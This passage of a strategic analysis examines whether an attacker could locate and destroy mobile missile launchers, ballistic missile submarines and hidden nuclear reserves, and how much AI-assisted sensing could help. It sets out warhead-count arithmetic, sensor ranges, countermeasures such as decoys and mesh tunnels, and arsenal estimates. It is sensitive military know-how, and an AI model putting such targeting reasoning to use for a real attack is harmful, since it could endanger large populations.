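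The radar can also lose a launcher when it turns. The radar measures only motion towards or away from the satellite, so a launcher driving across its line of sight vanishes from the moving-target display. Li calculates that this lasts 36 to 100 seconds, during which a launcher going 20 kilometres an hour covers 200 to 560 metres. If this happens at a busy junction, the operator may not know which reappearing vehicle is the launcher.

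The defender could also put a flat-sided cover over the launcher to deflect radar waves. Li assumes that an uncovered launcher has a radar cross-section (its apparent size to radar) of ten square metres. Reducing this to two square metres would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50. The attacker would need 200 satellites at 0.2 square metres, and 2,139 at the theoretical limit of 0.01.

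Some of this analysis is out of date. A larger constellation would let several satellites watch the same road from different angles, so a building or a turn would seldom hide a launcher from all of them. Launching 2,000 satellites is also no longer far-fetched, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 communication satellites in operation by April 2024. But Li's figures are for satellites with large, powerful radars, which remain much more expensive than communication satellites.

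*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, reaches a similar conclusion with a more recent model. MacDonald simulated different radar constellations, the attacker's growing uncertainty about each launcher's position, and attacks on a peer and on a weaker opponent. Tracking launchers required 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald thought even such systems were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously, because the defender has countermeasures that are cheap or already available. As satellites get cheaper, the cost of tracking may fall below this estimate, so the case for the launchers' survival depends increasingly on the countermeasures.

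Small chances of losing a launcher also add up. If satellites keep track of it through 99 percent of 13-minute passes, and failures are independent, the chance of tracking it without a break for a full day is only about one in three. Otherwise, the attacker must find and identify the launcher again.

### What AI can add

AI could help most with this second search. Software can sort through far more images than human analysts can and flag the few that might show a launcher. It can also combine radar images with other evidence, such as radio transmissions that satellites have triangulated or, as Pimpale suggests, footage from civilian dashboard cameras.

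By 2016, neural networks could distinguish ten types of military vehicle with about 99 percent accuracy on MSTAR, a public set of good-quality American radar images from the 1990s. But each image had one vehicle in the middle, and the software only had to choose its type. Finding one launcher among thousands of similar trucks, some of them under nets, is much harder, and the MSTAR score gives little idea of how well software would do it.

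An attacker could also use AI to learn how launchers move. If a unit nearly always shelters in one of a dozen places, the attacker can aim at those places instead of searching 1,260 square kilometres. This would partly make up for gaps between satellite passes. The defender can respond by choosing routes at random, and could use similar software to look for habits in its own movements.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) agrees that machine learning could help locate launchers, but argues that its value is limited because a disarming strike needs real-time information. It also warns that an opponent can fool neural networks with misleading inputs or corrupt the data used to train them. Researchers have since shown that printed patterns placed on or around cars can hide them from software that examines aerial photographs. Such patterns may not work against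 radar, and an attacker who combined several sensors would be harder to fool.

Testing the attacker's software is a more basic difficulty. Fetter and Sankaran note that the defender may never practise with all its countermeasures in peacetime. The software might then have to handle some of them for the first time during the strike, when the attacker would have no chance to correct its errors.

### When every alarm needs a warhead

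In a first strike, the attacker has to fire at anything it cannot rule out, so a false alarm uses up warheads rather than just a few minutes of an analyst's time, as it would in ordinary intelligence work. Suppose 132 launchers are hidden among 200,000 ordinary trucks, and software correctly flags 99 percent of the launchers. The table shows how many warheads the attacker would need, depending on how often the software mistakes a truck for a launcher. It uses Li's lower figure of eight warheads for each moving target.

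| Trucks mistaken for launchers | False alarms | All alarms | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 2,131 | about 17,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 331 | about 2,650 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 151 | about 1,210 |

With an error rate of one in 100, an analyst could discard 99 percent of the trucks at once and check the rest later. A strike with the same error rate would need more than four times as many warheads as the whole American stockpile. To use only the 1,770 warheads on missiles or at bases, the attacker would need an error rate below about one in 2,200, even if it attacked no silos.

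A stricter matching threshold would reduce false alarms, but the software would miss more launchers. Even with a 99 percent chance of detecting each launcher, the chance that it finds all 132 is only about one in four. Checking each vehicle several times helps if the errors are independent, but much less if the same truck looks like a launcher every time, as a good decoy is designed to.

### How the defender can reply

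A defender can make decoys look like launchers or make launchers look like ordinary trucks. Fetter and Sankaran think the second approach can be particularly effective. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile small enough to fit in a vehicle that looked like a common semi-trailer truck. Even in the sharpest satellite images, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of such trucks on Soviet roads. Pimpale notes that decoy launchers are less economical because they need crews and must behave like real ones. Fake radio signals are much cheaper, and a state could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

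Launchers can evade satellites by making short moves between shelters, but only while satellite coverage has gaps. In a 20-minute gap between passes, a launcher can drive about 13 kilometres and get under a roof. Jamming can blind a radar or fill its images with false echoes, but it also reveals the jammer's position, so the defender would need decoy jammers too.

Russian and Chinese analysts have also written about attacking American satellites to disrupt the tracking of mobile targets. A constellation of hundreds of satellites is hard to disable because its owner can absorb losses and launch replacements, but even a brief interruption would give launchers time to scatter. After an hour without coverage, the attacker would have to search 5,030 square kilometres for each launcher that had kept moving, as shown in the table above.

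Pimpale considers tunnels the most effective reply. A metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and a layer of cloth on top blocks cameras. Ukraine has already tried mesh tunnels over roads as protection against drones. Pimpale thinks a defender could build them within months, probably over a few hundred miles of remote government road, because mesh would cut off phone and satellite navigation signals on public highways. The attacker might then look for engine exhaust seeping through the mesh with lasers in orbit, though nobody has shown that this could pick out a single vehicle. (Deep tunnels can also hide missiles the attacker has never counted, which is a separate problem.)

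A short network of covered roads is seriously vulnerable because mesh and cloth hide a launcher but do not protect it from a blast. By Li's figures, about 84 warheads, fewer than one for each of China's 132 launchers, could cover 300 miles of road without the attacker knowing where any launcher was. If the same launchers were spread across the national road network, attacking them could require more than a thousand warheads, even if the attacker had just located every one. A defender would therefore do better to use covered roads to make the attacker lose track of the launchers, then send them out among ordinary traffic.

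## Ballistic missile submarines: finding every one at sea

Unlike a mobile launcher, which can be seen on the road, a submarine can stay out of sight for its whole patrol. To remove this leg of the triad, an attacker would have to know the position of every ballistic missile submarine at sea at the same moment, precisely enough to hit it, and destroy each one before its crew could fire.

Navies keep their patrol schedules secret, so the numbers at sea in this table are outside estimates. The Russian warhead figure is a fleet average.

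| | Boats in the fleet | Usually at sea in peacetime | Warheads on one boat | Patrol areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | eight or nine | about 90 | open Atlantic and Pacific |
| Russia | 13 | perhaps one or two | about 70 | Barents Sea, Kara Sea, Sea of Okhotsk |
| China | 6 | about one | 12 | South China Sea, Yellow Sea |
| Britain | 4 | one | about 40 | Atlantic |
| France | 4 | one | about 80 | Atlantic |

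In a surprise attack, only the United States would have more than a few boats at sea. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each boat, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 90 percent chance of destroying China's single boat but only a 39 percent chance of destroying all nine American ones. If Russia sent eight boats to sea in a crisis, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 43 percent.

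### How quickly a sighting loses its value

A submarine moving at a quiet 5 knots covers about 9 kilometres an hour, so the area to search grows quickly after a sighting, as it does with a mobile launcher. The area is about 270 square kilometres after one hour and about 155,000 after a day, which is larger than England.

According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine about 3.6 kilometres away. If the attacker knows a boat's position when launching a missile with a 12-minute flight time, one such weapon is enough, because the boat moves less than two kilometres before the missile lands. The attacker needs at least seven if the sighting is an hour old, and nearly 3,800, more than the whole American stockpile, if it is a day old.

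The attacker also has little time once a submarine starts to fire, since its crew can launch all its missiles within minutes. Pimpale suggests that weapons in orbit could strike the submarine after its first launch revealed its position, limiting it to one or two missiles. One or two missiles from an American submarine with the usual load would carry about five to nine warheads.

### How sonar works

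Radio waves and light do not travel far in seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar detects sound without emitting any. A long line of underwater microphones, called hydrophones, picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller, and a computer compares it with the background noise. The longer the line, the better it can pick out sound coming from one direction amid the surrounding noise. Passive sonar normally gives the direction of the source but not its distance.

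Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites Chinese researchers who calculated how far away two American passive systems could hear a submarine in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands:

| | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array fixed to the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

A missile submarine on patrol does not need to move fast, so the first column applies. The ranges are usually shorter in shallow water, where sound fades faster.

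Submarine builders reduce noise by isolating the machinery from the hull and reshaping the propeller, while the sea itself has become louder. In the Barents Sea, background noise has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold rise in intensity, as shipping increases. In the deep South China Sea, it can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. When a submarine is quieter than the water around it, a more sensitive microphone helps little because it also picks up more of the sea. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had heard the other.

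Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine and measure its distance. Pimpale puts the range of powerful low-frequency systems at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, so its crew has a chance to leave. Soft coatings on the hull also absorb some of the sound. Navies can make active sonar harder to avoid by placing silent receivers far from the source, but this works best in waters where they can install and protect the equipment.

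Trailing a submarine for weeks is much harder than detecting it once. A hunter that knows only the direction of a sound must keep manoeuvring and compare bearings from different positions to estimate the distance. To do this undetected, it must be able to move faster than its target while staying quieter. Stefanick concludes that a hunter without both advantages cannot rely on passive sonar for a long trail.

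### The Cold War tracking record

The United States once had both advantages, and its record is the strongest evidence that submarines at sea are not always safe. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines had important successes that most analysts have underrated.

Geography at first helped the United States find Soviet missile submarines. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so boats from the northern bases had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get close enough to the United States. The US Navy laid hydrophones there as part of its Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). In the deep ocean, layers of water can bend sound back and forth and carry it for hundreds of miles, so the hydrophones could give a boat's rough position. Aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed down that position.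 In 1969 the attack submarine *Lapon* followed a Soviet missile boat for 47 days.

According to *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), trailing Soviet submarines depended on the boats staying fairly noisy, their commanders remaining unaware of how often they were being followed, and their patrols continuing in the open ocean. All three conditions weakened. The Soviet Union built quieter submarines and learned a great deal from John Walker, an American navy communications specialist who spied for it. As its missiles gained range, its boats could fire from what analysts call bastions, seas near home where ships, aircraft and other submarines protected them.

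The United States adapted too, towing hydrophone arrays behind ships to listen where it had no fixed ones and tapping Soviet naval cables on the seabed. David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the 1980s, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

This testimony is impressive, but it is an admiral's recollection of peacetime tracking. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the evidence that Long and Green collected but expects critics to object to how often they write "likely" and "could have". According to *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, the US Navy at its peak followed most of one important class of Soviet missile boats, which would not have been enough for a disarming strike.

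The Soviet Union also had warning of American intentions. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would lead a reasonable analyst to expect attacks on Soviet missile submarines. One Soviet precaution was to search behind a departing submarine for anyone following it, which the CIA called "delousing".

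The United States has probably lost much of this ability. It had 96 attack submarines in its Atlantic and Pacific fleets in 1985 but 50 in 2022. In 2021 an American general described Russia's newest cruise missile submarines as "nearly on a par with ours", and US naval intelligence had earlier judged Russia's newest ballistic missile submarines only slightly noisier than the cruise missile submarines. China's ballistic missile submarines are louder, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began.

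### Searching a defended sea

Stefanick considers an American search for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Each patrols its own area of 600,000 square kilometres. The United States knows the boundaries of these areas and sends two attack submarines to each. The attack submarines move at 10 kilometres an hour and detect anything within 10 kilometres on either side, so each pair needs about 63 days to sweep its area once.

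If the missile submarine stood still, one sweep would be certain to find it. But it moves, and may enter water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it after *t* days is then roughly:

chance of finding a boat = 1 − e^(−*t*/63)

The results for 60 and 180 days below are Stefanick's, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Length of search | Chance of finding a given boat | Chance of finding all five |
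|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.6% | one in a billion |
| 60 days | 62% | about 10% |
| 180 days | 95% | 77% |
| 242 days | 98% | 90% |

Stefanick assumed, in the hunters' favour, that they would have no false alarms and face no opposition. The calculation also counts a boat as found if the hunters detect it at any time during the search, but a disarming strike would require them to keep following the first boat, perhaps for months, until they had found the last. American submarines patrol an area about ten times larger, so the same search would take about ten times as long.

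In a bastion, the attacker's submarines must also avoid being detected. Suppose one attack submarine searches for each of the five missile submarines, and in any given hour the defender's sensors are three times as likely to detect it as it is to detect its target. Each attack submarine then has a one in four chance of detecting its target before being detected itself, and the chance that all five do so is about one in a thousand. Even after an attack submarine finds its target, the missile submarine can lead it past the defender's sensors.

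An attacker could avoid searching for submarines at sea by waiting outside their ports and following each one as it left. Stefanick considers this the most plausible approach, but the attacker would have to begin in peacetime and commit a large share of its attack submarines to the task. The defender knows where its own submarines leave port, so it can concentrate its sensors there.

### Newer ways to find a submarine

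A submarine leaves a turbulent wake and sets off waves below the surface, and these can slightly change the pattern of ripples above. Radar satellites can sometimes see the change. American and Soviet scientists worked on this from the 1970s, and Chinese researchers have since simulated it. They found that radar could identify a wake in favourable conditions, but that the chance falls dramatically if the submarine is slow or deep, or if the wind is strong. Slow and deep is how a missile submarine normally travels. Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar can reliably track one in the open ocean. Pimpale is more hopeful about shallow bastions, where a boat can't go as deep, and suggests secretly adapting communication satellites to act as radar receivers. (The same satellites might also help find mobile launchers.)

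**Lidar** measures distance by timing laser pulses, and a pulse that bounces off a submarine returns sooner than one that goes deeper. Pimpale gives a current depth limit of about 200 metres and says China is trying to reach 500. Water absorbs and scatters the light in both directions, so each extra metre of depth is harder to reach. A satellite in low orbit passes over about seven kilometres of sea every second. Stefanick calculates that it would need a two-kilowatt laser and about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide hull three times.

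Clouds block lidar, as they do satellite cameras, so an attacker would have to wait for a clear day. Whether this works depends heavily on the climate and the number of boats. Cloud covers 50 to nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait on average. If five boats were in places with independent weather, each clear half the time, an attacker who checked once a day would wait an average of about a month for all five to be clear at the same time. If each place were clear only 20 percent of the time, the average wait would be more than eight years.

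**Magnetic sensors** detect the distortion a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The effect shrinks with the cube of the distance, so detecting a submarine six times farther away takes a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Stefanick gives a typical range of about one kilometre. In 2017 Chinese researchers reported a superconducting detector that might reach six kilometres. Even at that range, a navy would need more than 26,000 fixed sensors to cover three million square kilometres, roughly the size of Russia's patrol areas. A more sensitive detector would also be easier to fool with a magnetic decoy.

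**Seabed arrays** have the best record of any method, but mostly against louder submarines in deep water. If each array could detect a slow-moving submarine 30 kilometres away, about the middle of the range for the Miyako Strait, covering those three million square kilometres would take more than 1,000 arrays, and covering the American patrol areas would take more than 10,000. Arrays also need cables or other links that an opponent can cut. They are much more practical for a state guarding its own coast, and both Russia and China are building them. In 2017 China announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

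**Underwater drones** could follow submarines more cheaply than crewed boats can, as Horowitz and colleagues suggested in 2019, but energy is a serious constraint. A Chinese study put the range of a large drone with an improved power source at about 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots, or about 12 days of travel. Following one submarine on a 70-day patrol would take six such drones in succession, and nobody could know in advance where each handover would happen. Stefanick estimates that if drones could call for a replacement from 10 kilometres away, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones waiting in position. The submarine might also hear a drone's call for a replacement.

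Pimpale suggests powering the drones with small nuclear sources so that they last longer. Stefanick replies that a quiet nuclear-powered drone would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine. Pimpale's most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, which every working reactor emits. Neutrinos are hard to detect because they pass through almost anything. Physicists have recently detected them with only three kilograms of material, but the detector was about 20 metres from the core of a large power station. Finding a much smaller reactor across an ocean would require new physics or an enormous detector.

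### What AI can and cannot add

AI can help an attacker make better use of weak signals. In the most plausible version, which Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours, software would combine sonar, magnetic readings, radar images, intercepted messages and spies' reports to find faint patterns that people miss. In most systems, each sensor processes its own data and sends only a short report of any detection. Software that combines the raw data first can find a submarine that no single sensor could detect, but the sensors then have to send far more data, which is difficult underwater.

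With enough training data, neural networks already classify sounds better than older software. Stefanick finds that the most successful systems combine them with models of how sound moves through the ocean, but that even these perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise. If false alarms become too dense, a tracking program can lose its target even with unlimited computing power, because too many different paths fit the same data. AI may raise the density at which this happens by rejecting more false alarms, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached the hydrophone or an image that cloud blocked.

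The defender may gain more from the same software. A defender can record its home waters continuously and knows where its own boats are, so it has much better training data than an attacker, who may have few recordings of the newest submarines. The defender can also use AI to make decoys more convincing, although simple ones may be good enough. A loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine can waste a hunter's time, and Russia has advertised an underwater drone that imitates a submarine and can travel 1,400 kilometres.

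AI could have a larger effect by speeding up research. Generous, Cook and Pruet argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that AI agents can try thousands of ideas for the cost of one human attempt, as long as each idea is cheap to check. One of their examples is finding new ways to identify underwater vehicles. Their argument seems right for software tested on existing recordings. It is less convincing for a new sensor, because someone has to build it and test it at sea, in different seasons and against a quiet submarine that is trying to hide.

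### A century of progress in ten years

Submarines serve for so long that even research speeding up gradually could matter. The United States formally began building the first Columbia-class boat in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. It expects the class, which will replace its current missile submarines, to serve until late in the century.

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made progress that would take a century at the old rate. Before the last of the twelve planned boats first went to sea, sensing would be fifty years ahead of what the boat's designers could have expected by the end of its life.

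They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. The arithmetic is sound, but a century of progress in sensors would not necessarily make submarines easy to find. A magnetic sensor 1,000 times as sensitive has only ten times the range. In Stefanick's search, ten times the detection range would cut the time needed for a 90 percent chance of finding all five submarines from 242 days to about 24. That would be a serious threat in a long war, but the searcher would still be far from knowing where every boat is at a given moment. The scenario is more worrying if faster research reveals a signal that nobody now knows how to detect.

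### Will the oceans become transparent?

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Pimpale agrees that no country can find all of another's submarines today but thinks a state with a large enough lead in AI could build a sufficient surveillance system in two to four years. Pimpale estimates that designing and building a new submarine would take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI, so the defender might be unable to replace its boats in time.

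Stefanick's forecast assumes that the major powers will improve their technology at similar rates and that each will find it easier to protect nearby waters than to search distant ones, while Pimpale's assumes that one state pulls far ahead. The published evidence better supports Stefanick's forecast, since every known detection method has a short range, depends on favourable conditions or needs an enormous number of sensors. But the Cold War shows that an opponent's large technical lead can make submarines much less safe than their owner believes.

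Pimpale's timetable depends heavily on manufacturing, which Pimpale considers the greatest uncertainty. The defender also has quicker options than building a new submarine. It can change its patrol routes, deploy decoys, jam radar satellites or send more of its existing boats to sea. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each boat, putting three on patrol instead of one lowers the chance of destroying them all from 90 to 73 percent. China and Russia have the most to gain from sending out more boats in peacetime, because they have several in port and few at sea.

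Better submarine tracking could be dangerous even if an attacker still could not find every boat. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could weaken a state's confidence that it can retaliate and make a pre-emptive strike more tempting. A government cannot easily tell whether an adversary is secretly following its submarines, so in a crisis even a false suspicion could add to the pressure to launch on warning.

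## Forces outside the three legs: uncounted warheads, tunnels and unconventional delivery

A disarming strike also requires a complete target list. A strike on every known silo, launcher, submarine and bomber would still fail if the victim had a dozen missiles in a tunnel that nobody had noticed. The attacker can estimate how reliable its missiles are by counting failed tests, but it has no good way to check that its list is complete, because analysts cannot count sites they have never found.

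If an attacker knows where a bunker is, it hardly matters whether the bunker holds 50 warheads or 80, because the same explosion would destroy them all. Knowing how many warheads an enemy has but not where they are, as with mobile launchers in a crisis, is a much bigger problem. The worst case is a group of sites, or a whole class of weapon, that the attacker does not suspect exists, because it will not be looking for them.

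A spare warhead also needs something to carry it. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in storage and another 1,020 retired ones, largely intact, awaiting dismantlement. Russia could use few of these to retaliate if its missiles, submarines and bombers were destroyed. Spare missiles are more dangerous to an attacker. The Pentagon estimates that China has 550 DF-26 missiles for 300 launchers, so a surviving launcher might fire twice, though only at targets in the region.

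### How outsiders count warheads

Fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that explode in a nuclear weapon, sets the firmest limit on the size of an arsenal. Analysts calculate this limit by estimating how much a country has produced and dividing by the amount in each warhead. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would take 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium and 45 to 75 tonnes of enriched uranium, or 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium and 15 to 25 kilograms of uranium each. In 2023 an international panel of experts put China's stocks at about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of uranium, enough plutonium for roughly 725 to 970 warheads and uranium for 560 to 930. Kristensen and colleagues also put the limit at about 1,000 warheads.

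The limit could rise. By some estimates, two new Chinese reactors could yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 80 to 110 more warheads. China says the reactors are for civilian use, but it has not reported its separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017.

Analysts also count launchers in satellite photographs and estimate how many warheads each one has. Chinese missile bases increasingly follow standard layouts, which makes new ones easier to recognise. The number of warheads is harder to establish. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's figure for China only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They searched commercial images and found no signs of the large-scale missile loading that the Pentagon believes has taken place in these silos.

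Official statements are a third kind of evidence. In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, published an estimate of Russia's arsenal, the first from the US government in more than thirty years.

| | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| China | 620 | about 460, with no warheads for the new silos, to about 1,000, the limit set by fissile material |
| Russia | 4,400 | about 3,600 to 4,600, depending on the number of shorter-range warheads |
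| North Korea | about 50 | up to about 90, if it has turned all its fissile material into warheads |

The North Korean figures are SIPRI's for January 2025. The ranges for China and Russia follow from the numbers that Kristensen and colleagues report.

These estimates are closer to one another than independent estimates would be. After Strategic Command gave a figure of about 4,600 for Russia, Kristensen and colleagues raised their own estimate of its shorter-range warheads to fit. SIPRI's tables summarise work that the same researchers publish elsewhere. Kristensen and colleagues warn of an echo chamber in which governments and outside experts build on each other's numbers.

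### How wrong the estimates have been

In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. Independent analysts had also overestimated the stockpile. In the mid-2000s the Federation of American Scientists announced that China appeared to have some 200 warheads, half as many as previously thought.

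Since then, the errors have mostly been underestimates. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a poor record of assessing China's growth, and quotes the head of Strategic Command saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made." Yet the Pentagon has dropped its projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035, and its latest report describes slower production. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon reached the 1,500 figure by simply extending the growth rate of 2019 to 2023.

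Forecasting an arsenal is harder than counting existing weapons, so this record somewhat exaggerates how little an attacker would know. The attacker would also have spies and intercepted messages that outside analysts lack. But a disarming strike allows hardly any error. An estimate of China's arsenal accurate to within 5 percent would be very good by historical standards, and it could still miss 31 warheads.

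Some errors favour the attacker. In early 2024 US intelligence reported that corruption in China's rocket force had left some silos with lids that would not open properly. Satellite images that spring showed covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs. An attacker who believed the silos worked would have wasted warheads on them, but sparing them on the assumption that they were broken would have risked the loss of a city.

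### What the end of New START removed

Satellite images can show how many silos and submarines Russia has, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. The United States and Russia also exchanged totals twice a year. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. By January 2025, the US State Department could no longer determine whether Russia was within the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of 2024, but was confident that Russia had not exceeded it by a large number.

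The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that Russian officials have promised to observe the old limits as long as the United States does. Russia's compliance is difficult to verify without inspections.

Losing the treaty's notifications may hurt an attacker more than losing its warhead counts, because extra warheads on a missile do not add targets. Each country had to tell the other when a new missile left the factory and when missiles moved between bases, which made it harder to build up a secret reserve. The treaty never covered warheads in storage or Russia's shorter-range weapons, and American estimates of Russia's shorter-range stockpile still range from 1,000 to 2,000 warheads.

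### China's "Underground Great Wall"

The best-known claim of a hidden arsenal concerns China's tunnels. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist at Georgetown University, and a team of students completed a three-year study based on press reports, military publications, blogs, Google Earth and Chinese television programmes. According to *China's Nuke Arsenal May Be Bigger Than We Thought* (2011), they said that 3,000 miles of tunnels might be hiding up to 3,000 warheads. American intelligence estimated about 300 at the time. John Bolton, a former US under secretary of state for arms control, called the students' work "remarkable", according to Georgetown University's *GU Students Help Discover China's Hidden Nuclear Tunnels*.

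Specialists disputed the figure of 3,000 Chinese warheads. Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, thought it was about ten times too high, mainly because China had not produced nearly enough fissile material. Even by the 2023 estimate, China has only a quarter to a third of the plutonium that 3,000 warheads would need. The researcher Jeffrey Lewis complained on his blog, Arms Control Wonk (2011), that Karber had ignored independent estimates based largely on US government data. Fox Business' *China's Nuclear Arsenal 'Many Times Larger' Than Previously Thought* reported that a Pentagon official said there were no plans to change the American estimate.

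Karber had asked why China would need so many tunnels for so few weapons. Acton answered in *An Alternative Explanation to the "Underground Great Wall"* (2011), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that China feared an American attack so much that it might well build 3,000 miles of tunnels to protect a small force. The length of the tunnels therefore cannot show whether China's arsenal is large or small. Fissile material is better evidence, and Karber's critics were right, since the Pentagon's count nine years later was less than a tenth of his figure.

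When China did expand its arsenal, it did so in the open. In March 2020 it began building three silo fields in its northern deserts, each covering roughly 800 to 1,100 square kilometres. Independent analysts had found them in satellite images by 2021.

The tunnels are still a serious problem for an attacker, even if they hold no extra warheads. A launcher inside a mountain is invisible to cameras and radar, and an explosion at the entrance may trap it without destroying it. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles, because the launchers are in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. They assume that tension would give China time to disperse the launchers and fit the warheads. Their conclusion is less certain for a surprise attack, because China keeps most of its warheads in regional stores and one central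 facility.

### Secrecy deters only if the enemy suspects something

A reserve that an enemy does not know about cannot deter an attack, and can only do damage after deterrence has failed. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds an automatic doomsday machine but delays announcing it, with fatal results. To deter an attack with hidden weapons, a state has to let its enemy suspect that they exist without revealing enough to help the enemy find them.

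China has long relied on an attacker's doubts, which can deter a strike even if they are mistaken. If American planners had believed there was even a 10 percent chance that Karber was right, they would have had to plan for thousands of warheads they could not locate. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) similarly argues that an attacker's system for tracking launchers could destabilise a crisis merely because the other side believes it works.

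But an opponent that suspects a large hidden arsenal may build more weapons of its own, or it may take more risks if it thinks the arsenal is small. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises the China specialist Tong Zhao's argument that Beijing expanded its forces largely because it believed its apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. If so, Chinese leaders had come to doubt that ambiguity about a small force was enough.

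In November 2015, Russian television showed, apparently by accident, a briefing slide about a giant nuclear torpedo. Most Western observers concluded that the leak was deliberate.

### Poseidon, the nuclear torpedo

The torpedo on the slide, now called Poseidon, is an unmanned underwater vehicle 24 metres long with a nuclear reactor. It would carry a warhead that may have a yield of several megatons, and a submarine would launch it towards a coastal city. It reportedly has a range of 10,000 kilometres and can dive to 1,000 metres, deeper than most weapons can reach. Because it would be out of radio contact, it would have to navigate and avoid defences largely by itself.

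When Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon and the cruise missile Burevestnik in 2018, he called them an answer to American missile defences. Geist and Lohn think Russian leaders were also worried about American weapons that could destroy their missiles on the ground. Poseidon avoids interceptors because it stays underwater.

At 100 kilometres an hour, the speed that Geist and Lohn suggest, however, it would need about four days to travel its full range. This makes it poorly suited to a surprise attack, but the delay need not matter for retaliation. The other country's navy would have time to hunt for it, and at that speed it would probably be loud.

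Poseidon's development has also been slow. Underwater trials began in December 2018, and Russia seems to have abandoned a test in November 2022. In October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the weapon's reactor had run for some time. Kristensen and colleagues did not think Poseidon was operational as of March 2026.

The *Belgorod*, a converted submarine that entered service in 2022, can reportedly carry six Poseidon torpedoes. The first purpose-built carrier, the *Khabarovsk*, can also carry six. It began sea trials on 17 August 2026, six years after it was due to join the navy, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). Russia is building at least one more boat and a special base for the weapon on the Pacific coast.

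### Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered cruise missile

Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by heat from a small nuclear reactor instead of burning fuel, so it could stay in the air for many hours and approach from any direction. It would fly far below the altitudes where US ballistic missile interceptors work, and a long detour could take it around many radars. Ordinary air defences might still shoot it down if they detected it.

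Kristensen and colleagues counted nearly a dozen failed tests of Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile. One missile was lost at sea, and an accident during its recovery in 2019 killed five scientists and two soldiers. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, but Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) reported that many Western experts were sceptical of the weapon. In October 2025 the Russian chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, which would be roughly the speed of an airliner.

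Russia may have since tested the Burevestnik again. In August 2026, both aircraft that Russia uses to track missile trials arrived at an Arctic airfield near the test site, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). The force table in Kristensen and colleagues' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists no Burevestnik launchers yet and gives 2028 as the deployment year.

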